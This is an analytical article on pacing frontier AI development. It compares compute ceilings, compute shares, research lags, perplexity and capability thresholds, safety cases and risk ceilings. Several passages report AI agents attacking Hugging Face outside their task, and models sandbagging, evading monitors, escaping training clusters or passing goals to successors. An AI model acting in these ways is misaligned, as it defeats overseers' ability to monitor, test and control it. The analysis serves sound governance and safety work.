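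Inspectors at a monitored facility would first determine whether chips are running existing models or training new ones, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how. Tamper-proof cameras would watch the hardware while sensors measured its power use and network traffic. Inspectors could rerun work that the developer had declared, and they would keep chips switched off if they couldn't verify what the chips were doing. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient, because inspectors could shut down the whole site as a last resort. They are much less confident about finding undeclared chips, since satellites reliably detect only sites with about 10,000 H100s or more.

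Aguirre relies more on the chips themselves. A cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to continue computing. Manufacturers could add many of the necessary features through software updates, though a robust version needs new hardware. Remote control would be less intrusive than having inspectors live at data centres. But Scher and colleagues point out that owners of existing chips could refuse to update them, and that nobody could do much about it without knowing where the chips are.

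### How long a ceiling holds

According to Barnett, a training ceiling works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and any model developers can train below the ceiling remains safe.

Better algorithms undermine the second condition. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink at the same rate to keep the same level of control. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to about 5 after one year, fewer than 2 after two years, and less than a single chip during the third. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2.

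MIRI's draft agreement also restricts research. Developers of monitored training runs could use only techniques on an approved list, and governments would forbid research that advances general AI or makes the agreement harder to verify. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

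Restricting research is the most troubling part of the plan because it means watching people for what they know, and its authors agree that it is normally a bad idea. But their arithmetic shows that a ceiling on computing power alone would lose its effect within a few years at the usual rate of progress. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that much algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, a ceiling would last longer than the threefold figure suggests, and governments might manage with lighter restrictions on research. Aguirre proposes a milder remedy, in which an international agency lowers the ceiling as algorithms improve. That works only while the ceiling remains high enough for inspectors to find the clusters that could exceed it.

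Distributed training undermines Barnett's other condition because developers can divide a run among sites that are each too small to attract attention. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting up bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* finds that runs divided this way could exceed MIRI's ceiling and both legal thresholds, at a cost that rises from millions of dollars to billions.

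The obvious response is to monitor smaller sites, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says monitoring would probably have to cover much smaller ones. Barnett suggests first trying a limit on the memory of unmonitored clusters, because that might be enough and would be less intrusive. Internet providers could also look for suspicious data transfers, though a competent adversary might disguise them.

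*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also reports a more basic objection from a critic named Mueller. He argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require control of computing in general, which he thinks is unrealistic at best. He is probably right about a limit low enough to cover home computers, and his objection gets stronger every year that governments wait. But today's frontier training runs still need enormous numbers of specialised chips, and a handful of companies make nearly all of them.

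### Sending all compute to customers

A government that wants to stop frontier training quickly could instead order companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes this as a stopgap. The group thinks the US government could impose this on American companies with almost no preparation, but it calls its ideas tentative because it put them together in about a week after the employees' letter in July.

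The rule is easy to state because it reserves all compute for customers, and any they don't use must sit idle. Companies keep earning money from their existing models, and the public keeps access to them. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of these proposals, Gan (2026) writes that a regulator would have to observe that no compute is being used to train or improve a model.

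That is simpler than judging the purpose of a research project, but it isn't trivial. Developers now train reasoning models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and grading the results. Generating those attempts is inference, so from outside it can look like serving a customer. A developer could have a friendly company generate the data and hand it back, or could store customers' conversations and train on them after the pause. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid developers to buy AI-generated data or to train on any data saved from customers' use of their models.

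The limits would leave some gaps, since developers could stock up on training data before the pause begins and their engineers could still find ways to run models more cheaply. Both would help a developer move faster after the pause, though neither would produce a new frontier model during it.

The larger problem is that the rule also stops companies from running safety research on their own chips. Much of the case for slowing down depends on giving that research time to catch up, so a long pause of this kind would waste much of the time it gained. Gan also studies a variant in which the compute freed from capability research goes to safety research. This fits the purpose of a pause much better, but someone then has to decide which research counts as safety research.

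### Minimum shares of compute

The AI Futures Project proposes two minimums for how a frontier company uses its compute. In its example, the company must use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. The company decides how to use the remaining 5%.

In Gan's illustration, an unregulated company uses half its compute for capability research and 5% for safety research, with the rest going to customers. If that company had a million chips, the minimums would cut capability research from 500,000 chips to no more than 50,000 and raise safety research from 50,000 to 250,000.

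However, shares don't limit the absolute amount of compute. Gan assumes that a company's compute doubles every six months. At that rate, 5% of its total would equal the original 500,000 chips after about 20 months. A minimum share gives a company less research compute than it would otherwise have, but unlike a ceiling, it lets the amount grow. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure capabilities and adjust the shares as it learned how well they were working.

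Auditors with wide access inside each company would check where the compute went. They could verify fairly easily that outside customers were using 70% of it. The share used for safety research would be harder to verify, because most research mixes safety with capability. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful. The company also understands its projects far better than any regulator does, and has a strong incentive to overstate how much they contribute to safety.

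One way around this is to require the company to publish what it does with the safety compute, including its code, with limited exceptions. If it used those chips for capability research, it would pay for all of the work and then have to share the results with every competitor. So it has little reason to cheat, and the auditor only needs to check that the company has published its work.

Companies don't want their most valuable code to leak. If they had to publish everything, they might do safety experiments on outdated systems, and the results could be useless for current ones. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a share of about 5%, small enough to do little damage even if companies misuse all of it. Companies could withhold code that reveals a model's design, and researchers could ask the auditors for further exceptions. If the arrangement produced useful safety work without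 too much capability progress, the government would raise the share to about 25%.

This is a clever solution, but its success depends on how much competitors can use the published work. A company might choose projects that mainly benefit its own models, whose design it is allowed to keep secret, so competitors would gain less from the results than it did. Publication also helps developers in countries without such a rule. The AI Futures Project's modelling assumes that the safety compute would advance capability as much as doubling the free 5% would. That is a guess, but it allows for some unavoidable leakage from safety work into capabilities.

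The group also considers letting auditors judge whether unpublished work counts as safety research and estimate how much it would improve the company's models. This would protect secrets better than publication, but it would require the judgement that publication was supposed to avoid.

Fixed shares apply equally to every frontier company, so an official can't easily use them to punish one that the government dislikes. A bribed official could still ignore a violation, but it is easier to prove that a company missed a 70% minimum than that an expert's judgement was biased. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei considered a legal limit on the compute that companies devote to making AI more capable, but prefers rules based on what the models can do.

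### Keeping new models out of AI research

Another approach restricts which models may help build the next ones, without limiting compute. This targets the feedback loop that could sharply accelerate progress. That loop already seems to have some effect. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

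The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. In December 2026, for example, researchers could use only models from March or before. Companies could still train new models of any size and sell them immediately. The public would then get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it in their work, which would reverse the usual order and give society an earlier look at what is coming.

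The group also sees a safety benefit in the lag. A misaligned model that helps build its successor could sabotage the work or pass its own goals on to the successor. The lag would mean that the models doing the research were older and presumably less capable of this, and that people had already had nine months to find their flaws.

Amodei wants a shorter but legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to develop later frontier models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a qualified agency could extend this period and that the law would cover only frontier companies. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei's comparison to a "control rod", which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

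Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day wait between finishing training a model that advances the frontier and using that model for research meant to advance upcoming models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

The comparison to a control rod makes most sense for full recursive self-improvement, because a wait between generations then limits how many there can be in a year, however fast the models work. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, Amodei's legal proposal four to six, and the nine-month lag about four every three years. Today, people still do much of the work and older models can help during the wait, so two weeks makes little difference.

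Someone who doubts that AI will soon accelerate its own development should expect a research lag to slow progress only a little, while someone who fears an intelligence explosion should expect the lag to slow it considerably. The AI Futures Project hopes that sceptics might support a lag for this reason.

Compliance is difficult to check, though, because auditors must decide whether what a model is doing counts as AI research, whereas inspectors enforcing a ceiling on computing power look at machines. Designing a new training method clearly counts, but fixing a bug in software that researchers happen to use, or summarising a paper for one of them, is a less clear case. The AI Futures Project's version of the limit covers any assistance with AI research, which leaves less to argue about but interferes much more with ordinary work.

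The exemption for safety has the same weakness as a minimum share of safety research, since companies can call a project safety work even if it also improves the next model. The AI Futures Project suggests combining the lag with a minimum share of compute for published safety research, and forbidding companies to use any other compute for AI-assisted safety research. Companies could then use the exemption only for work they publish.

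Companies might also avoid a required wait by dividing one large improvement into several modest ones, each arguably too small to trigger it. Developers now release models often enough to make this possible. Amodei's legal wait applies to a model that is much more capable than earlier ones, and Anthropic's applies to one that advances the frontier, so somebody has to decide when an update is big enough to qualify. The AI Futures Project's version is stricter in this respect because it depends on a model's age, not on how much better it is.

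For now, Anthropic decides all of this for itself. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by a software developer, points out that Amodei doesn't say in his essay that anyone checks the 14 days or publishes a record of which jobs used the new model. The developer adds that Amodei makes the best case against his experiment when he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

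This criticism is right about the voluntary rule, and Amodei would probably agree, since he uses the same point to argue for a law. But to enforce a wait of any length, a law would need auditors who can see which model did which piece of research inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators aren't getting all of it, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

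## Limits set by measured capability or assessed risk

A limit on a model's measured capability, or on the risk it creates, applies however the developer built the model. It therefore doesn't loosen as algorithms improve, as a ceiling on computing power does, and it doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as research, as a delay before new models can be used for research does. It is also closer to what people are worried about. But testers have to find out what the model can do, or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and they usually can't start until the developer has trained it.

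### OpenAI's two principles

Altman and Brockman proposed two principles for the whole industry in their statement of 30 November 2026. The first is a limit on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and this limit would rise over time. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At any given time, the limit would therefore be the next threshold for which nobody has yet demonstrated sufficient safeguards.

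OpenAI wants the test at the first threshold to focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes "I will cheat here" in its reasoning before it cheats is more monitorable than one that cheats without writing anything down.

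Testing whether a model can be monitored is a sensible place to start. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could tell that many agents knew they were outside their task, but only because the agents had written it down. A monitorable model isn't enough, however, since OpenAI had that evidence and was still slow to connect the attack to its own agents. A good test would also have to cover the developer's monitoring.

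*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. A competitor that skipped the monitoring could use that compute to increase capability, which is one reason OpenAI wants the standards to apply to everyone.

OpenAI doesn't say how far above human intelligence AI should be allowed to go. It calls this a question for society and accepts that applying the standards will take some judgement.

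### Perplexity

A capability threshold needs a scale. OpenAI proposes perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ, used alongside other evaluations.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next, in text that it didn't see during training:

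perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the correct one. Suppose a model reads three tokens and gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that predicted every token correctly with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

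Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, because it equals the prediction error that developers try to reduce during pretraining. In the example, the log-perplexity is about 1.39.

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published log-perplexities for OpenAI's models in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He measured them on the company's internal code because OpenAI relies on those numbers most. The table converts them into the geometric average probability that each model gave to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms, which are standard for this measure.

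| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Abilities Pachocki connects with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model that OpenAI tested on open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

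Such small differences in predicting text can matter a lot because, once a model has learned spelling, grammar and common phrases, much of what remains is hard to predict without understanding the content. For example, knowing what a program is supposed to do helps in guessing its next line. Pachocki argues that pretraining creates most of a model's abilities in this way, and that later training and prompting mostly draw them out.

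Perplexity is a practical measure because developers can keep using it as models improve, whereas models soon outgrow single benchmarks. It also takes better algorithms into account. If a developer found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, the model could fall under a compute ceiling but would still be subject to a limit on perplexity. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* wasn't sure that perplexity is the right measure for pacing but thought it much better than compute alone, since a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

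Pachocki wants a limit soon because he thinks progress in pretraining could suddenly speed up. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when a new model started solving one after another. He thinks a similar jump could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring probably wouldn't keep up.

He therefore proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

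These are still only plans. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. He also didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

### What perplexity misses

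Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't measure the gains from reasoning. A model has the same perplexity whether it answers immediately or reasons for an hour first, although the reasoning lets it solve much harder problems.

Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the company's progress in that period came from reasoning and other post-training. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly better than GPT-4's score, it would have done little to hold back OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2. Restraining them would have depended almost entirely on the "other evaluations" in OpenAI's proposal. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a perplexity limit would do more now, but developers who reached it would have a strong incentive to go back to improving their models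 in other ways.

Comparing companies' scores is also difficult. Companies test on different text, and some text is easier to predict. They also split text into tokens differently, which changes the score even when two models predict equally well. Suppose the three tokens in the earlier example make up a phrase, which that model gave a probability of 1/64. A second model splits the same phrase into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/8, so it also gives the phrase a probability of 1/64. Its perplexity is 8, while the first model's is 4.

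Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests using bits per byte instead. This measure divides the total uncertainty by the length of the text in bytes, so the number of tokens doesn't affect the score. A probability of 1/64 corresponds to 6 bits, and both models in the example score 6/12, or 0.5 bits per byte.

Companies would still need to share a test text, as OpenAI and Microsoft have done. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI, so the scores are directly comparable. For an official limit, an outside body would probably have to hold the text and keep it secret, because a developer that had it could train on it.

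It is also hard to decide where to set a limit based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. Some of what people write is unpredictable, so perplexity can't fall below a certain floor, but nobody knows where that floor is. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in ability. Evenly spaced perplexity thresholds could then mark very uneven increases in what models can do.

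Nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which score, either. Pachocki says this, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, remarked that no one on Earth had predicted it. Mowshowitz adds that the breakthrough in mathematics came with a lower perplexity but wasn't necessarily caused by it, since the models were also improving in many other ways.

Perplexity seems more useful as a warning than as a limit. If a developer's score suddenly falls, its new model may have abilities nobody has thought to test for, so the developer has good reason to stop and examine it before going on. The scores don't need to be comparable between companies for this. Mowshowitz makes a similar point when he urges Anthropic and Google to publish their scores. Anthropic has said it prefers to evaluate capabilities directly, though he complains that it hasn't named an alternative measure.

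### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Frontier companies already have policies that specify which safeguards they need once a model reaches a threshold for a particular dangerous ability. These policies slow development only if the safeguards aren't ready.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model at this level, if suitably equipped, can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, largely on its own. The designation required stronger safeguards, but OpenAI could still release Astra.

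A threshold like this is much easier to connect to a danger than a perplexity score is. But the company bound by the policy can also change it, even just as its models reach the thresholds. Constantin reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold. A rewrite prompted by the Hugging Face attack may well make the rules stricter.

Anthropic used to pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

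Anthropic's pledge to pause used to depend only on its own safeguards, but it now also depends on its competitors' progress. This makes the promise weakest when the race is close, which is also when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. The argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops alone, less careful ones will take the lead. That may be right, but a pledge that depends on competitors' progress is a poor substitute for a rule that applies to every company.

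Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals. One was to build an internal system that could find as many ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as all the participants in its public reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company reached this goal in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target. The goal is specific enough for outsiders to ask whether Anthropic met it, but it concerns the quality of one safeguard and doesn't determine how capable the next model may be. Anthropic seems to recognise this limitation. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development because rules against releasing dangerous models may not be enough.

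### Safety cases

With a capability threshold, the developer can continue unless testers find a dangerous ability. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to give a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. Regulators use safety cases in fields such as nuclear power.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the grades it gets. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late.

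For example, a developer might claim that a model can't reach the internet during training. It would support the claim by describing the barriers around the model and reporting what happened when other models tried to get through them. OpenAI says it already does some of this by cutting its training clusters off from the internet and having teams of its strongest models try to escape. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

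OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration. It doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge unpredictably at each level of capability. Nobody can calculate what the next model will be able to do the way an engineer calculates how much load a wing will bear, and the evidence that the model can't escape may come from attempts by less capable models.

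At OpenAI, the groups that can check a safety case are part of the organisation that wants to release the model. An internal advisory group may review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

### Thresholds set by law

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, Amodei proposes letting the government block the release of models found to pose unacceptable risks. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which have to pass safety tests before an airline can fly them. Under his plan, any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute would have to be tested by a qualified outside body. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make those dangers grow faster.

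By November the head of Anthropic wanted to go further. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that his fifth principle for legislation would let the government block training as well as release when a model's capabilities pass set limits and safeguards haven't improved to match. Companies would also have to assess the risks of training models and using them internally. Covering training and internal use is important because a model can attack other computers or be stolen long before customers get access to it.

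Anthropic's lobbying has been less ambitious. In October it circulated a bill to federal lawmakers. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Politico's description of the bill, under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

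Those conditions would make it hard to act early. Limits on capability are supposed to stop a developer well before a catastrophe, but a government that has to show an imminent risk may need to wait until the dangerous model exists and someone is about to misuse it. The Hugging Face attack was far below either figure. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but says this is the only federal bill Anthropic has supported. He predicts, in remarks reported by Common Dreams, that the company will keep opposing strong legislation. Amodei says passing his five principles will be one of his top priorities, so lawmakers could test that commitment by writing them into a bill.

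Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulating models case by case will fail because nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model could pose in the future. They say companies would keep taking the same risks, "but now with a stamp of approval."

Critics are right that tests can show a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than they can show it doesn't. The harm this causes depends on what the law tells regulators to do when they are unsure, which Amodei's proposals leave mostly open. If a model may go ahead unless testers find a problem, weak tests will let dangerous models through. If the developer must instead prove that the model is safe, weak tests will stop nearly all models, which is close to the halt that stricter critics want.

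### A ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project considers a limit on risk the ideal form of regulation, if governments can make it work. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how much risk each company will cause over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require every company to stay below a maximum level of risk.

The AI Futures Project gives 1% a month as an example of this maximum. It assumes that AI developing at full speed would take 1.5 years to get from Automated Coder to Top-expert-dominating AI. It supposes that this pace would bring a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce the chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, this is roughly 1% a month for each. The group says it is highly uncertain about these numbers.

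One can check the result by treating the three companies' risks as independent and spreading them evenly. The chance of at least one takeover in m months is then:

total risk = 1 − (1 − 0.01)^(3m)

After 17 months this is about 40%. By the same method, a 75% risk over 18 months is about 2.5% a month for each company, so companies would have to cut their monthly risk by more than half to meet the ceiling.

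The formula also shows a weakness in monthly limits. If companies reduced their risk by going more slowly, and the same development took three years, a risk of 1% a month would add up to about 66%. To keep the total at 40%, the monthly limit would have to be just under 0.5%, and companies might not be able to stay below that and still reach a given capability by a deadline. The risk wouldn't be spread evenly, though, and the AI Futures Project expects it to be lower in the early stages.

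Even 1% a month is very high by the standards of other industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure for each hour of flight. The AI ceiling is about 14,000 times higher per hour, and the failure in question is the permanent loss of human control, possibly with extinction. The group still thinks companies would find 1% very hard to achieve. They might need plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than they expected, or for catching a model trying to get unmonitored access to their data centre.

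A risk ceiling gives companies a reason to do anything that makes AI safer, whereas a limit on compute only gives them a reason to use less compute. Under a risk ceiling, a company could choose a design ten times less efficient but easier to monitor. If it caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, it could withdraw that model and keep working with others. The ceiling would also slow development most at the highest capability levels, where mistakes are most dangerous and AI can help most with safety research. Fixed shares of compute gain most of their extra time earlier, when that time is less useful.

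Assessors who look only at next month's risk may undervalue research whose benefits come years later. They may also miss the harm a company does by advancing methods that its competitors can steal.

### Cheating on the tests and pressure on the testers

A capability limit gives developers a reason to want low test scores. They could deliberately train a model to underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model a little more on the tested tasks. If its score suddenly jumped, that would suggest it already had the ability. AI auditors could also search the company's research for signs that the company had taught the model to fail.

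These methods are plausible, though the group's confidence in them is based on judgement rather than tests. They also deal mainly with cheating by companies, but models may underperform on their own initiative if they can tell when someone is testing them, and Pachocki expects them to get better at this.

Developers could also manipulate perplexity. In the earlier example, a developer could make the model output half the probability it actually gives to each correct token. The perplexity would double from 4 to 8, and the model would look worse without having lost any ability. An inspector would need to run the actual model instead of accepting the company's figures.

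Risk estimates leave even more room for manipulation, because nobody can check an estimate of a 1% chance of catastrophe against experience. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to say their models are safe, and admits that it is hard to build an institution that resists this pressure. Mowshowitz thinks a company like Meta or xAI could probably game any risk report requirements if it wanted to. He says even Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept another for its real decisions.

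A government could also affect the outcome by choosing the assessors and their weights. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.5%, 1% and 3%. With equal weights, the average is 1.5% and the company has to slow down. If the government gives the most worried assessor a weight of 10% and the others 45% each, the average is just under 1% and the company can continue. Using the same weights for every company, as the AI Futures Project proposes, makes it harder to single out one company but doesn't stop a government from favouring optimistic assessors. Amodei wants to restrict the government's power to block models to his four areas of risk, with protections against political favouritism.

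The AI Futures Project would set the maximum risk according to how far the United States could reduce the risk by acting alone, then lower the maximum if China adopted similar rules and raise it if China sped up. The 1% figure therefore reflects what the group thinks one country could achieve in a race, not a judgment that the risk is acceptable. Scher and colleagues reject even a 10% chance of extinction, so they would probably not accept a rule designed around a 40% chance of takeover, however honestly the assessors applied it. The AI Futures Project also wants to move from national to international limits as early as possible, partly because a country that isn't racing could keep to a much lower maximum.

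## How to work out the capability level a limit leads to

A limit on compute or dates doesn't specify a capability level, so finding the resulting level means identifying the sources of growth the limit doesn't restrict and calculating how much they improve AI while it is in force.

### A frozen ceiling on training compute

Suppose again that effective compute grows 15-fold a year because training compute grows fivefold and better algorithms multiply that by three. If governments freeze the size of the largest permitted training run, effective compute grows only threefold a year, from better algorithms.

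This doesn't mean that progress falls to a fifth of its former speed. Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. The right comparison is between the logarithms of the two growth rates:

ln 3 / ln 15 = 1.10 / 2.71 ≈ 0.41

Capability would keep growing at about 41% of its former speed.

Logarithms also give the date at which developers reach a particular level. Let R be the effective compute that the level requires, divided by what the ceiling permits with today's methods. Let a be the factor by which algorithms improve each year. Then:

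years to reach the level = ln R / ln a

For example, governments might set a fixed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP on training runs, as in MIRI's draft agreement, to prevent a model that would take 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. R is then 100. The table shows how long the ceiling would delay that model at three rates of algorithmic progress. The last column shows the delay if the ceiling instead started at 10^24 FLOP and grew 5-fold a year.

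| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Years to reach the level with compute frozen | Years if compute also grew 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The freeze gains about two and a half years at the lowest rate and about four months at the highest. The 60-fold figure is probably too high here because it measures catch-up. Under a ceiling that covered everyone, developers would have no new, larger models to learn from, though they could still try to distil the old ones.

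Ho and colleagues provide a way to check the 41%. They separated the effect of compute from that of algorithms with this equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b rises as algorithms improve. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Meta used the same methods and data throughout each generation, so differences in capability within a generation should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which means algorithms improved roughly 6-fold a year.

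With training compute fixed, capability would therefore rise by about 0.3 units a year on their scale, which is 55% of the actual frontier's 0.55 units a year. This is higher than the 41% from the first calculation mainly because they estimate faster algorithmic progress. Using 6-fold instead of threefold progress in the first calculation gives 53%.

The close match shows the method is consistent, but the inputs are very uncertain. Estimates from the three Llama generations ranged from no algorithmic progress to a 50-fold improvement each year. The corresponding rise in capability was 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so a frozen ceiling might cut progress by more than four-fifths or hardly slow it.

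Ho and colleagues found that METR time horizons grow about 7.6-fold for each 0.55 units of capability, so the central estimate of 0.3 units corresponds to about threefold growth. If a model could do ten-hour tasks when the freeze began, its successor a year later could do 30-hour tasks, compared with 76-hour tasks without the freeze.

These figures assume that governments set the ceiling at the size of the largest run so far. A lower ceiling would also put new models behind existing ones at first. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A developer that started with the same methods but could use only 10^24 FLOP would need a fivefold improvement in algorithms to match it, which takes about 18 months at the threefold rate. The calculation also leaves out inference, so developers who run their models for longer could reach a given level sooner than the table suggests.

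### Whether algorithms would keep improving

The frozen-ceiling calculation assumes that algorithms improve as fast under a ceiling as they did before it. They may improve more slowly, because researchers test new methods by training models and would have less compute for this.

An earlier MIRI study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), looked at how much compute such research takes. Barnett catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models they were based on. For each one, Barnett took the paper that introduced it and added up the operations used to train every model in its experiments. The study also recorded the combined speed of the researchers' chips, since some methods need many chips to test but hardly any training.

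The transformer's inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. MIRI's proposed ceiling for a single training run is 25,000 times higher. The developers of ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, used a negligible number of operations but had hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 improvements, including ZeRO, took negligible compute to develop. Many of these nine do the same calculations more efficiently, so researchers can check them without training a whole model.

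Barnett then calculated how many of the improvements researchers could still have discovered under various limits. They could have discovered about half if each project's experiments had to use no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, and also about half under a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

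Losing half of all improvements could still slow progress a lot. If the lost half had contributed as much as the rest, a threefold yearly improvement would fall to about 1.7-fold, the square root of 3. All the times in the table's middle column would then double, so the level that took 4.2 years to reach would take 8.4. But these limits are much tighter than a ceiling on training runs, which would let researchers run any number of smaller experiments.

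The study also counted improvements without measuring how much each one helped. In a small experiment, researchers could discover a scale-dependent method of the kind Gundlach and colleagues identified, but gain little from it because the ceiling would prevent the large runs in which it works best. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that algorithmic progress might be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, although they lacked the data to test this. A low ceiling could therefore slow progress even if it prevented no discoveries.

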